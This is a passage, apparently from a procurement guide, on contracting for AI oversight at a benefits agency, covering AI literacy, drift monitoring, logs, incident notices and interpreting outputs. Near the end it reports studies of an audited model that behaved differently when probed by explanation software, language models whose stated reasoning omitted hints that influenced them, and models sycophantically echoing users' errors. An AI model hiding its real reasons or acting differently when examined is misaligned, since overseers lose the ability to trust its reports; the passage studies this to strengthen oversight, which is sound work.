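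The amended article also states that organisations need not guarantee any particular person's level of literacy. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that they do not need certificates, standardised courses or an AI officer either. They should still consider what their staff already know, the system's context and risks, and the people affected by it.

This standard is reasonable for a small shop whose staff use a chatbot to write advertisements, but it would be a poor one for people who decide whether someone keeps their benefits. For high-risk systems, Article 26 separately requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, so the agency couldn't rely on Article 4 alone once that duty begins.

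AI literacy is also mostly general knowledge. An overseer can learn from any decent course that language models sometimes invent sources, but only someone with results from the screening tool can tell them about the claimants with two jobs. The Bundesnetzagentur suggests starting with the basics of AI and then covering the particular system and the person's role. The buying agency needs the seller's help with those later stages. Article 4 does not oblige the seller to provide it, because each organisation has to support its own staff and the people who operate or use AI on its behalf. The contract therefore has to require that help.

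The German regulator also recommends keeping records of training, and warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if harm results. A buyer therefore has its own reasons to keep the seller's course materials and a list of who attended.

### When the seller cannot list the limits

These duties work best for a product with a single use. Suppose the agency also buys access to a large language model, which caseworkers use to summarise claimants' letters, draft replies and look up rules. The seller has probably never tested it on the agency's letters. The model might summarise a typed letter well and a handwritten one badly, and a new version might reverse some of these results. No manual could list all the model's limitations, and parts of the list would soon be out of date.

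If another company developed the model, the seller will likely pass through that company's commitments and be unwilling to promise more, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses*, a set of sample terms with drafting notes. The agency might then receive the developer's public documentation with the seller's branding.

That documentation will often include benchmark scores. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what an accuracy of 85% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, would mean to an everyday user. It suggests plain summaries of expected performance and reports on how a model behaves, partly to correct how people generalise from the behaviour they have seen. For example, a caseworker who has seen the model write an excellent letter might assume that it also used this year's benefit rates.

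A seller can still truthfully state which version it is supplying, what tests it has run or received from the developer, which inputs the product accepts, what faults other customers have reported, and whether the model can change without the buyer's agreement. It can't honestly give an error rate for letters it has never seen, but it can list the uses it has not tested. A statement such as "We have not tested this product on benefits law" is useful, but few sellers will volunteer it, so the buyer should ask for it in the contract.

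### What the buyer has to find out by trial

Both clause sets in the Digital Transformation Agency's template let the buyer test the system. One version of the template's optional testing clause also lets the buyer abandon the purchase after a trial and pay only what was already due. That version is the better choice for a buyer unsure about a general-purpose model, because the trial may be the first time anyone has measured the model on the buyer's own work.

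If the agency tested the model on 200 real letters and experienced caseworkers found ten bad summaries, the measured error rate would be 5%. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. That range is narrow enough to decide whether someone must check every summary, but too wide to show that one version is slightly better than another. The pattern of errors may matter more than the rate. If six of the ten bad summaries came from the 20 handwritten letters, the agency has found a limitation it can explain to overseers in one sentence. It should keep the letters and use them to test the model again when the seller changes it.

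A trial reveals much less about the fraud the screening tool misses. Of the 9,415 claims it doesn't flag each month, ten are fraudulent, so the agency would have to investigate about 940 to expect to find one. A seller with several customers could pool their investigations and would probably get a better estimate than any single agency could alone. The contract can require the seller to share those results and describe the claims investigated, so that the agency can judge whether those claims resemble its own.

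### Whether knowing the limits changes what people do

There are good reasons to doubt the assumption behind all these clauses, that people who know a system's limits will use it better. Human-factors researchers first described automation bias in aviation, among trained professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Experience helped the radiologists catch wrong suggestions, but not reliably. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

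Telling people the error rate seems to help a little. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked 175 university students to diagnose a fictitious disease by judging which of two colours of cell was more common in a sample. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, always the same type. On those ten, students who had been told that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those told that 80% were correct and 29% for those given no figure. Differences between the groups explained roughly 4% of the variation in errors, a fairly small effect.

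Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. Their conclusion is plausible, but the difference between the two informed groups was not statistically significant. The earlier studies they describe disagree about whether the wording matters. Lacson and colleagues found that people used an automated aid differently depending on whether it was described as "80% correct" or "20% incorrect". Kim and Song found that either description made people less likely to accept an AI's advice, with no difference between the two.

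The warning may have helped by making the students more cautious, rather than by teaching them the AI's error rate. When the researchers asked them to estimate that rate, the group given no figure came closest to the truth, even though it had followed the bad advice most often.

The second experiment supports this reading. About half of its 198 online participants received a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Those who were warned made errors on about 17% of the samples with bad advice, compared with about 30% for the rest, again a fairly small effect by the researchers' measure. In the third experiment, with 243 participants, people who received the warning still made more errors than people who worked without any AI.

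Those results probably overstate how well warnings would work at the benefits agency. The correct answer was on the screen, so participants who doubted the system only had to look harder at the colours, while a caseworker with doubts might have to ring an employer and wait three days for an answer.

General warnings can also make people reject good advice. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned some final-year high school students to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and its proper use. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations that were wrong half the time. Overall, they adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. The text did not significantly reduce this, but it made students ignore correct recommendations more often. TRR 318, the German research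 centre where Peters and Scharlau work, reports that in the pair's two image-classification tasks, urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

Overseers need to be able to tell good advice from bad, and being more cautious doesn't by itself make them better at it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured this ability and caution separately, varying how much detail people saw about an AI's advice. In one condition, participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the incorrect advice. In another, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice and overrode 35.4% of the incorrect advice. The display changed how readily people accepted the AI's advice but didn't detectably improve their ability to tell when it was wrong. Overall, participants followed good advice or overrode bad advice in about 64% of trials. The AI's advice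 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting it.

The benefits agency should be wary of a course whose only measured result is that people override the tool more often. But its caseworkers still shouldn't accept every flag, because most are wrong and a mistaken one can take away an honest person's income.

Longer or more specific teaching seems to work somewhat better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested an AI literacy workshop that taught middle-school students why language models fail and how to question them. According to AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, 76 students attended the two-hour workshop and 40 did not. On a set of science tasks, those who attended were more likely to reject vague prompts, asked follow-up questions more often (59% against 28%) and judged more accurately whether answers were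 correct. AI for Education calls the study small and its gains modest.

*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, by Ayre, Taba and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of a short animation and a set of images about using ChatGPT for health questions. The analysis included 592 Australian adults. On a five-point scale, intention to ask ChatGPT the riskier questions was about 3.1 among people who saw neither and between 2.4 and 2.7 among those who saw one of them. Intention to ask lower-risk questions did not change. An oversight clause should aim for this selective caution, but the trial measured intentions, which are easier to change than what people do with a full caseload.

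Some limitations depend on the overseer's behaviour. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied how language models agree with users who are wrong in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*. Users' errors spread into the AI's answers, which made both the advice and the users' final work worse. Teaching people about AI and how to prompt it reduced the direct copying of their mistakes but did not stop errors from spreading. A caseworker who asks the model, "This looks like fraud, doesn't it?" may get an answer that restates their suspicion in better wording. The seller's instructions can warn about this even for a general-purpose model, because the problem doesn't depend on the agency's particular letters.

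Asking staff whether they feel ready, such as on a feedback form, is a poor way to check that training has worked. AI for Education notes that students' confidence did not predict how well they used AI, and Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people with more AI literacy overestimated their performance more.

The buyer would learn more from supervised practice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends training clinicians with simulations that include deliberately wrong AI recommendations. None of the experiments above tested such practice on working overseers, so the case for it rests mostly on common sense, but it at least measures whether overseers can spot the system's errors. The seller can help by supplying examples of cases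 its system is known to get wrong.

The agency could write this into the specification as a set of, for example, 40 flagged claims from past investigations. About 34 should be honest, to match the agency's real workload, and some of those should come from people with two jobs. The trainer should count both the fraudulent claims that caseworkers clear and the honest ones they wrongly confirm as fraud, because a caseworker scored only on the second could get full marks by rejecting every flag.

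## Monitoring for malfunction

Overseers who know a system's limits at delivery still have to notice if it gets worse. Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the Australian clauses both call for overseers to be able to detect anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance. Neither text defines these terms, which overlap but suggest different things to look for.

An anomaly is an unusual pattern, which may be harmless. If nearly all of Tuesday's flags fall on claims from one town, the benefits agency's screening tool may be broken, or a gang may have filed a batch of false claims there. A dysfunction occurs when part of the system fails to do its job, such as when a data feed stops passing payslips to the tool. Unexpected performance means results that differ from what the buyer had reason to expect, even if every part works as built. This could happen if people start committing fraud in ways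 the training data didn't include.

Caseworkers will notice within hours if the tool crashes, because no flags arrive. They are less likely to notice if it keeps running but gives worse answers, because their screens look much the same. Ordinary software contracts mostly cover crashes. A screening tool could catch no fraud and still meet the targets suggested for cloud services in the notes to the Digital Transformation Agency's template, under which the seller should respond within an hour when most features are unavailable, fix the problem within three hours, and keep the service running 99.5% of the time each month.

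### A decline that nobody sees

Suppose the tool used to flag 90% of fraudulent claims but now flags only 60%, while still flagging 5% of honest claims. With 100 fraudulent claims a month, it now misses 40 instead of 10. Caseworkers see none of those 40 because they receive only flagged claims.

The total number of flags falls from 585 to 555, which could easily happen by chance. The number of frauds that caseworkers find among the flags falls from about 90 to 60, and a manager who kept count would probably notice. But the count would look almost the same if the tool were working perfectly well and there were simply less fraud:

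| | Normal month | Tool gets worse | Fraud falls by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Claims flagged | 585 | 555 | 557 |
| Frauds among the flags | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Frauds missed | 10 | 40 | 7 |

The agency can see only the two middle rows. A manager could therefore report a failing tool as a successful deterrent.

To find out which has happened, someone has to investigate claims that the tool did not flag. A random check of 300 unflagged claims would find on average 0.3 missed frauds before the fall and 1.3 after it. One month's check is weak evidence, because there is about a 28% chance that it finds nothing after the fall and about a 27% chance that it finds at least one fraud before it. Over a year of monthly checks, the expected totals are about 4 and 15, which are much easier to tell apart. But by then the tool would have missed about 480 frauds instead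 of 120, and the checks would have increased the caseworkers' reviews by about half.

The agency can do this with fewer checks if the seller supplies the tool's score for every claim, including those it didn't flag. If half of the missed frauds were among the 500 unflagged claims with the highest scores, checking 300 claims drawn from that group would find about 3 frauds a month before the fall and 12 after it. The agency should still check some of the other claims, because a new kind of fraud might get a very low score.

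### How well people watch for rare faults

Research on attention suggests that telling an agency's staff to stay alert may not be enough. In a 1948 study, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

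People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, a task much like screening baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Some of those misses were probably hasty key presses, since Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared in a similar task if people could correct their last answer.

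Experienced professionals show the same pattern in their own work, so haste doesn't seem to be the only cause. In a study reported in 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known diagnoses into ordinary breast screening, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

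An experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, published in 1993, is closer to the caseworkers' situation. Participants worked on simulated flight tasks while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed to correct a problem. Participants caught about 82% of these failures when the system's reliability changed every ten minutes, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. When watching the gauges was their only task, they did well in both conditions.

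Caseworkers have many other tasks, and a buyer wants a system whose reliability is constant. The experiment suggests that these are poor conditions for noticing a failure. It probably also overstates how well the agency's caseworkers would do, because the participants could see every failure on the gauges if they looked, while a missed fraud doesn't appear on a caseworker's screen.

A contract should therefore ask for alarms and scheduled checks rather than rely on general vigilance. The software could alert a supervisor when the share of flags that caseworkers confirm drops for two weeks running, or when an unusual number of claims arrive with blank fields. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray screening so that staff regularly have something to find. The agency could similarly mix old fraud files in with current claims, provided that a test claim can never affect a real person's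 payments.

### What the logs should contain

Alarms and checks depend on logs, the automatic records of what a system has done. Both clause sets in the Digital Transformation Agency's template require logs that can record the system's decisions and outputs. The logs must also cover events that could indicate a risk to someone's health, safety or rights, or lead to a substantial change in the system. The bespoke set adds an optional right to see the logs in real time. Access ends with the contract, so an agency that expects later appeals or investigations should copy the logs before then.

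These terms might not give the agency what it needs to find the decline in the example. They don't mention the version of the model or the caseworker's final decision, and a seller could argue that a claim the tool passed without comment involved no "output" to record. The agency can settle this in the specification by requiring an entry for every claim, flagged or not, with:

- the date, the score and the model version;
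- the inputs that the tool actually received, and any error messages;
- what the caseworker decided, and the result of any later investigation.

The model version would show whether the decline began with an update. The inputs would show, for example, that the payslip field had been blank since 3 March. The last item has to come from the agency's own case files, so the contract should state who will connect the two systems and who will pay for it.

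How long to keep the logs depends on how long faults take to detect. GSA's March draft required contractors to preserve relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. That may be long enough to investigate a break-in, but it would be too short for a fall in accuracy that takes the agency most of a year to confirm. However, complete logs of benefit claims contain a great deal of personal information, so keeping them longer increases the privacy risk. The same draft required the contractor to log and justify any access its staff had to government data, and to let the government see those records. The agency would do well to include the same requirements in its contract.

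### Testing for drift

Testing for drift means measuring a system's accuracy repeatedly to see whether it changes. In the bespoke set of the Digital Transformation Agency's template, the seller tests and monitors the system as often as the buyer specifies. If the buyer writes "annually", a drop in accuracy could go unnoticed for up to a year. An optional term requires a report every three months, with the result for each test case, the stability of the system's performance, and the root causes of any failures.

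The off-the-shelf set also requires the seller to test and monitor, but it doesn't mention drift. It also exempts the seller from certain monitoring duties, including checking for bias and harm, when outputs are based solely on the buyer's own inputs and configurations. Drift may well show up only in those outputs. For example, if a new kind of fraud spreads among one agency's claimants, the seller's general tests won't detect the resulting drift. The buyer of a standard product should assume it must do this monitoring itself or pay someone to do it.

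The cheapest test is to run the tool on a fixed set of old cases. The agency could keep 200 confirmed frauds and run them through the tool every month. A tool that catches 90% of them flags about 180. If the rate fell to 60%, it would flag about 120, a drop large enough to notice without statistical analysis. This test detects only changes in the software. If fraudsters change their methods, the tool will still flag about 180 of the old frauds. Random checks of live claims can catch that kind of decline, though slowly, so the agency needs both. Comparing the two also helps to find the cause. If results get worse on the live checks but not on the fixed set, the claims have probably changed rather than the tool.

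The agency shouldn't let the seller build the product around the test cases. Zava advises buyers to keep control of the cases and the method for judging the results. GSA's March draft offered similar protection by treating the government's benchmarks as government data that officials need not disclose to the contractor.

The seller still has to provide a way to run the tests, preferably on the live system with the buyer's own settings. Under the final GSA clause, the contractor only has to make best efforts to supply the tools for the government's own tests. Zava suggests trying the tools during the pilot, because a demonstration on a separate copy wouldn't show how the live system behaves.

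### When the seller changes the model

A change of model is one of the more likely causes of a sudden decline in performance, and the buyer can prepare for it if the seller gives notice. The Digital Transformation Agency's template requires 90 days' notice of modifications to the service, including changes to the algorithm and retraining of the model. The notice must describe any effect on performance, and the change must then pass the same acceptance tests as the original product. If the change later proves to have materially reduced what the service can do or made it unfit for purpose, the buyer can demand a plan to fix the problem. If the seller doesn't fix it in the agreed time, the buyer can terminate the contract or buy less of the service.

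This is a strong term, but it has two drafting problems. The clause lists retraining as a modification, while the template's definitions state that a modification "does not include Retraining". A seller could rely on the definition to retrain the model without notice, so the buyer should delete those words. The clause also covers error corrections, so read literally, it would make the seller wait 90 days to release a repair, although another clause sets a repair time in business days, which the buyer fills in (the default is five on the government's purchasing panel). The buyer could exempt urgent repairs from the wait and instead require notice on the day of release and tests soon afterwards.

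The seller may also be unable to promise 90 days' notice. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, an American AI developer, which told its customers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November, 61 days later. A company whose product runs on that model couldn't have given its own customers 90 days' notice.

GSA's final clause allows for cases where a third party controls the retirement date. The contractor must then pass on the notice within five business days of receiving it and make best efforts to provide access to the successor as soon as it becomes available. This is more realistic than a fixed 90-day period, but it could leave an agency with very little time. Zava would ask to see the developer's original notice alongside the contractor's proposed dates, which would at least show whether the contractor had used up some of the notice period itself.

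Where the 30-day trial period for a major version applies, an agency has to be ready to use it. Random checks of live claims would reveal almost nothing in a month, but running the 200 old frauds through both models takes an afternoon. The agency could also run a month's claims through both and investigate only those on which they disagree. If the models agree on 9,850 claims out of 10,000, investigating the other 150 is enough to show which did better that month, because any mistakes they share cancel out. The trial doesn't work if the old model is no longer available or if the agency has to build its tests after the notice arrives. Testing tools can also be withdrawn, and Zava notes that OpenAI scheduled its own evaluation service to shut down on 30 November as well.

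The separate seven-day notice period in the GSA clause starts when the contractor identifies a harmful change, which could be long after the change took effect, so the notice is not advance warning. The notice must describe the change and its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and the negative effects found. The threshold for notice has also risen slightly since March. The draft covered any service change that materially increased bias or had certain other bad effects, while the final wording, as Will quotes it, begins with a "material change that materially increases" bias. A contractor can now dispute whether the change itself was material, as well as whether its effect was. If the model stays the same while the claims change, there is arguably no change to report.

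Under the Digital Transformation Agency's template, the buyer of a bespoke system can also require the seller to keep a certain number of earlier versions, with a record of the main differences, and to go back to one on request. Going back to an earlier version is a good remedy for a bad update, but it won't help if fraudsters have changed their methods, and it may be impossible if another company has retired the underlying model.

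### Incident notices

The contract also needs to cover faults that the seller discovers first. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's template, the seller must notify the buyer "immediately" of an AI incident or an AI hazard. An incident is an event in which the system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, including infringement of people's rights and disruption of government services. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The off-the-shelf clauses require notice when the seller knows of or suspects an incident or hazard. The bespoke clauses refer only to the incident or hazard itself, so a buyer may want to extend them to suspected ones.

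The fall from 90% to 60% might not count. The agency loses money to fraud, but a seller could argue that the tool only failed to prevent that loss and didn't cause it. An optional trigger for a system that is "malfunctioning or producing incorrect or harmful AI Outputs" seems to cover the fall. However, it also covers the 495 incorrect outputs that the screening tool produces in a normal month, and the agency would gain nothing from an urgent notice about each of them.

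A numerical trigger would work better, and the buyer can add one using the template's option to require notice of any circumstances set out in the specification. The agency could require notice if the tool catches fewer than 85% of the fixed set of old frauds, or if another customer reports a fault in the same version. The second trigger is particularly valuable because an agency cannot learn about other customers' problems by watching its own system.

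The template's support clause imposes a much broader duty. The seller must immediately tell the buyer about any condition, or potential condition, in the cloud service that might "affect the Buyer". A buyer who removes the support terms because another team handles maintenance would lose this protection.

American and European deadlines apply to narrower events. Under the final GSA clause, the contractor has 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. That deadline doesn't apply if a model gets worse without a violation. The EU AI Act normally gives the provider of a high-risk system up to 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities. The provider must separately inform deployers, where applicable, when it takes corrective action because a system doesn't comply with the Act.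 A contract can require the seller to tell the buyer earlier, while the seller is still investigating.

### The Post Office Horizon case

Horizon was accounting software, not AI, but it shows how much harm can follow when knowledge of a system's faults doesn't reach the people who rely on its output. The Post Office, owned by the British government, began installing it in branches in 1999. Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, supplied and maintained it. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally made the subpostmaster who ran the branch pay the difference. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases connected with Horizon, and the Post Office was the prosecutor in about 700 of those cases.

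In 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon software had caused errors in branch accounts. Fujitsu's engineers had been recording faults for years in a Known Error Log, which subpostmasters could not see. Subpostmasters saw only a shortfall and could not tell whether a software bug, a theft or a mistake at the counter had caused it. Detailed transaction records also existed, but the Post Office's contract with Fujitsu limited how many requests for them it could make each year without paying extra.

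In 2010 staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss a bug in the Horizon accounting software that had affected about 60 branches. It could make a branch's accounts appear to balance when they did not, and the software gave the branch no warning. A note of the meeting recorded worries that news of the bug could damage confidence in Horizon and affect ongoing court cases. That autumn a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, of theft without hearing about the bug. She went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

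A clause requiring Fujitsu to notify the Post Office would not have been enough to help her, since people at the Post Office already knew. The benefits agency should therefore decide in advance who receives a fault notice. If only the contract manager receives it, caseworkers will keep confirming flags and appeals staff will keep defending them. The contract must also let the agency share the information. The bespoke set in the Digital Transformation Agency's template lets the buyer disclose the seller's explanation of an individual output to the people affected and use it in legal proceedings. The agency could extend that permission to fault reports, so that a claimant who contests a flag can find out whether the tool had a known fault when it raised the flag.

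## Interpreting outputs correctly

Interpreting an output correctly means knowing what it means, how likely it is to be right, and what it does not show, though neither Article 14 of the EU AI Act nor the Australian clauses define "correctly". A subpostmaster looking at a Horizon shortfall, for example, could read the number but had no way of knowing what it was evidence of.

Interpreting an output correctly is narrower than understanding the system in general. A caseworker may know that the benefits agency's screening tool often flags people with two part-time jobs, but not know whether the 0.8 beside a claim is a probability. Interpreting an output correctly also differs from agreeing with it. A caseworker who reads a flag as "worth checking, probably honest" has interpreted it correctly even if the claim later proves fraudulent, whereas treating the flag as proof would be a misreading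 even then.

### What a flag means

The tool flags 90% of fraudulent claims, so it is tempting to conclude that a flagged claim is 90% likely to be fraudulent. The real figure is about 15%, because the tool flags 495 honest claims a month as well as 90 fraudulent ones:

90 ÷ (90 + 495) = 15.4%

The 90% is the chance that a fraudulent claim is flagged. The caseworker needs the chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent, which also depends on how rare fraud is.

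The same calculation in odds shows how much a flag should change a caseworker's mind. Before the tool runs, the odds of fraud are 1 to 99. A flag is 18 times as likely on a fraudulent claim as on an honest one (90% divided by 5%), so it multiplies the odds by 18. The odds are then 18 to 99, or 2 to 11. The flag is strong evidence, but fraud is so rare that the claimant is still probably honest.

A caseworker can add further evidence in the same way. Suppose the bank statement doesn't match the payslip, and such mismatches are 11 times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones. The odds of fraud rise to 22 to 11, or a two-thirds chance. But this only works if the mismatch is new evidence. If it was the reason the tool flagged the claim, the caseworker has counted it twice. This is one of the better arguments for requiring the seller to show which inputs contributed to a flag.

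Trained professionals often get this kind of calculation wrong. In 2007 the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues reported asking 160 gynaecologists about a screening test with figures close to the agency's. In their example, 1% of women had breast cancer, and the test detected 90% of cancers but gave a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. With these figures, about 10% of women with a positive result have cancer, but only 21% of the doctors chose that answer, and most chose 81% or 90%. After a training session on converting the percentages into counts of people, 87% chose correctly. The seller could do that conversion for the caseworkers by showing a line on the screen such as "Of every 100 flagged claims, about 15 turn out to be fraudulent", provided the agency supplies its own fraud rate and updates it.

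Even when software correctly flags a claim, the flag doesn't show which statement is false, or whether the claimant lied or made a mistake. Between 2013 and 2015, software at Michigan's unemployment agency treated mismatches between claimants' and employers' records as fraud, in many cases without any human review. The agency later re-examined 22,427 of the automatic findings and concluded that about 93% did not involve fraud. Many of the mismatches were real, but a mismatch isn't evidence that the claimant intended to deceive the agency.

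### The figures a seller has to disclose

Besides its own estimate of how common fraud is, the agency needs the seller to disclose:

- how often the tool flags fraudulent claims and how often it flags honest ones, at the threshold the agency will use;
- the same two rates for different ranges of scores, and for the groups of claimants the agency names;
- whether a score is a probability or only a rank, and what share of the claims in the training data were fraudulent;
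- what counted as fraud in the seller's tests, and how the seller looked for frauds that the tool had missed.

The breakdown by group matters because 15% is an average across all flagged claims. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claims come from people with two jobs, fraud is no more common among them, and the tool flags 20% of their honest claims. It would flag 9 frauds and 198 honest claims in that group, so only about 4% of those flags would be right, compared with about 21% for everyone else. A caseworker who applied the average to both groups would be too suspicious of flagged claimants with two jobs and not suspicious enough of the others.

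The mix of cases in the training data can change what a score means. Fraud is rare, so developers often train a model on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest cases to give it enough examples of fraud. In such data, a score of 0.8 can correctly indicate an 80% chance of fraud. At an agency where 1% of claims are fraudulent, the same score would mean a chance of about 4%, and a score of 0.99 would mean a chance of 50%. Developers can correct for this, and a buyer should ask whether they have.

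The last item on the list guards against an inflated detection rate. If the seller never investigated unflagged claims, it doesn't know how many frauds the tool missed, and "90% of fraud" may mean only 90% of the fraud that somebody already found.

None of the main contract texts requires all of these figures by default. The Digital Transformation Agency's template addresses error rates only in a drafting note, and GSA's March draft covered "performance metrics" only if commercial documentation for them already existed.

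### When the output is text

The agency's language model produces letters and summaries, which usually have no score. GSA's final clause includes a requirement, quoted by Will, to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". GSA presumably wants the model to admit doubt in its answers, but the sentence literally requires the contractor to acknowledge uncertainty. It is also unclear whether the "reasonable efforts" standard earlier in the sentence limits this duty. An agency could state in its order that the model's answers must acknowledge uncertainty.

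A buyer can test how often a system gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered nearly every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The gpt-5-thinking-mini model declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have slightly preferred o4-mini, even though it was wrong almost three times as often.

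People seem to judge AI answers better when the answers express doubt. Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported an experiment in 2024 in which 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and were more often right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. This can only work if the expressions of doubt appear in the answers that are more likely to be wrong. A disclaimer on every letter would give the caseworker no reason to check one more carefully than another.

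### What contracts require the seller to explain

Contracts ask for several kinds of material that could help someone interpret an output. They differ in what a caseworker can do with them.

Clause 45.3 of the Digital Transformation Agency's template requires the seller of a bespoke system to provide information that lets the buyer understand "the logic behind an individual AI Output" and which features contributed to it. The buyer chooses whether to receive this information on request or with every output. Unless the contract sets a deadline, an explanation provided on request may arrive too late for a caseworker who has to decide the same day.

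The template's notes suggest adding the key factors behind the result and the changes to the inputs that would have produced a different one. Those changes can show a caseworker what to check. For example, if the tool would not have flagged the claim with a start date of 1 April instead of 1 March, the caseworker knows to check the start date. The notes also list the algorithm, the weightings of the most influential parameters and the source code, which an auditor might want but few caseworkers could use.

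Tracing connects an output to the input behind it. It would show, for example, that the tool had read a payslip of 1,200 as 12,000. The bespoke clauses require tracing only "where possible". The off-the-shelf clauses make both tracing and explanations of individual outputs optional. They also lack the bespoke clauses' permission to disclose those explanations, so a buyer who includes explanations should add that permission too.

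The EU AI Act lists correctly interpreting a system's output among the abilities overseers should have, but its disclosure requirements are less demanding. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, along with information that helps deployers interpret it. A provider could arguably comply by stating accurately that the system does not explain individual results.

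Reviewers could use the source links and summaries of steps in GSA's March draft to find where a process had gone wrong, for instance if the system had searched last year's rules, but not to tell how likely the answer was to be right. The draft also covered existing documentation of the system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters", but the government had to keep confidential material secret unless the law specifically required disclosure. That could have made it harder to show a claimant the reasons for a decision.

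An agency that relies on such records should also settle who owns them. The March draft gave the government ownership of outputs, including logs and metadata but not purely technical data. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final definition of outputs also excludes "technical system-level generated information" and underlying proprietary data. A contractor might argue that the first exclusion covers a record of the system's steps and the second covers a document in the contractor's knowledge base. The agency may need both for an appeal years later, so its order should give it the right to keep copies.

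### Whether explanations make oversight work

The case for explanation clauses assumes that the seller can produce an explanation, that the explanation reflects what produced the output, that overseers understand it, and that it helps them accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. If any of these assumptions is false, a seller could comply fully without improving any decisions.

Explanations of a system's output are usually easy to produce. If the screening tool adds up points for each feature of a claim, the list of points is a complete and exact explanation of the score. For a more complicated model, the seller can use software that estimates each input's influence, often by changing inputs and recording how the score changes. A language model will write a plausible reason for almost any output when asked.

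The explanation's accuracy is much less certain. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues deliberately built a model that based its predictions of reoffending on race but behaved differently when explanation software was probing it. Two widely used explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, then often attributed its decisions to harmless features. Few sellers would disguise a model this way, but the experiment shows that a buyer shouldn't treat such an explanation as proof that a tool is fair.

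A language model's explanation of its output can be misleading even if the seller has not deceived anyone. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so an honest explanation should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average, so length is not a sign of honesty. At the benefits agency, a model might adopt a caseworker's stated suspicion and then cite only the payslips to justify it.

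Another Anthropic study from 2025 examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the model approximated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the correct answer, 95, it described the standard textbook method of carrying the one, which wasn't the method it had used.

Other results are more encouraging. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is further south than another and then the reverse. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and supplied a convincing argument each time, at a rate of 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. In 2025, the research group METR found that when a hint was so complicated that a model had to work through it in writing, the written reasoning nearly always revealed that the model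 had used it. Written reasoning therefore seems more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer than when it only justifies an easy one.

These models are all old, and current ones may do better or worse, but the disclaimer in GSA's final clause suggests that GSA did not consider the problem solved. A contract can reduce the problem by keeping two kinds of record separate. Ordinary software can log which documents the system opened, which model handled the request and what input it received. The model's explanation of its conclusion is another model output, and the screen should label it as one.

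Overseers may also misunderstand a true explanation, or fail to use it. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants who estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Participants who saw a simple model with its workings displayed were better at predicting what it would do. But they were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

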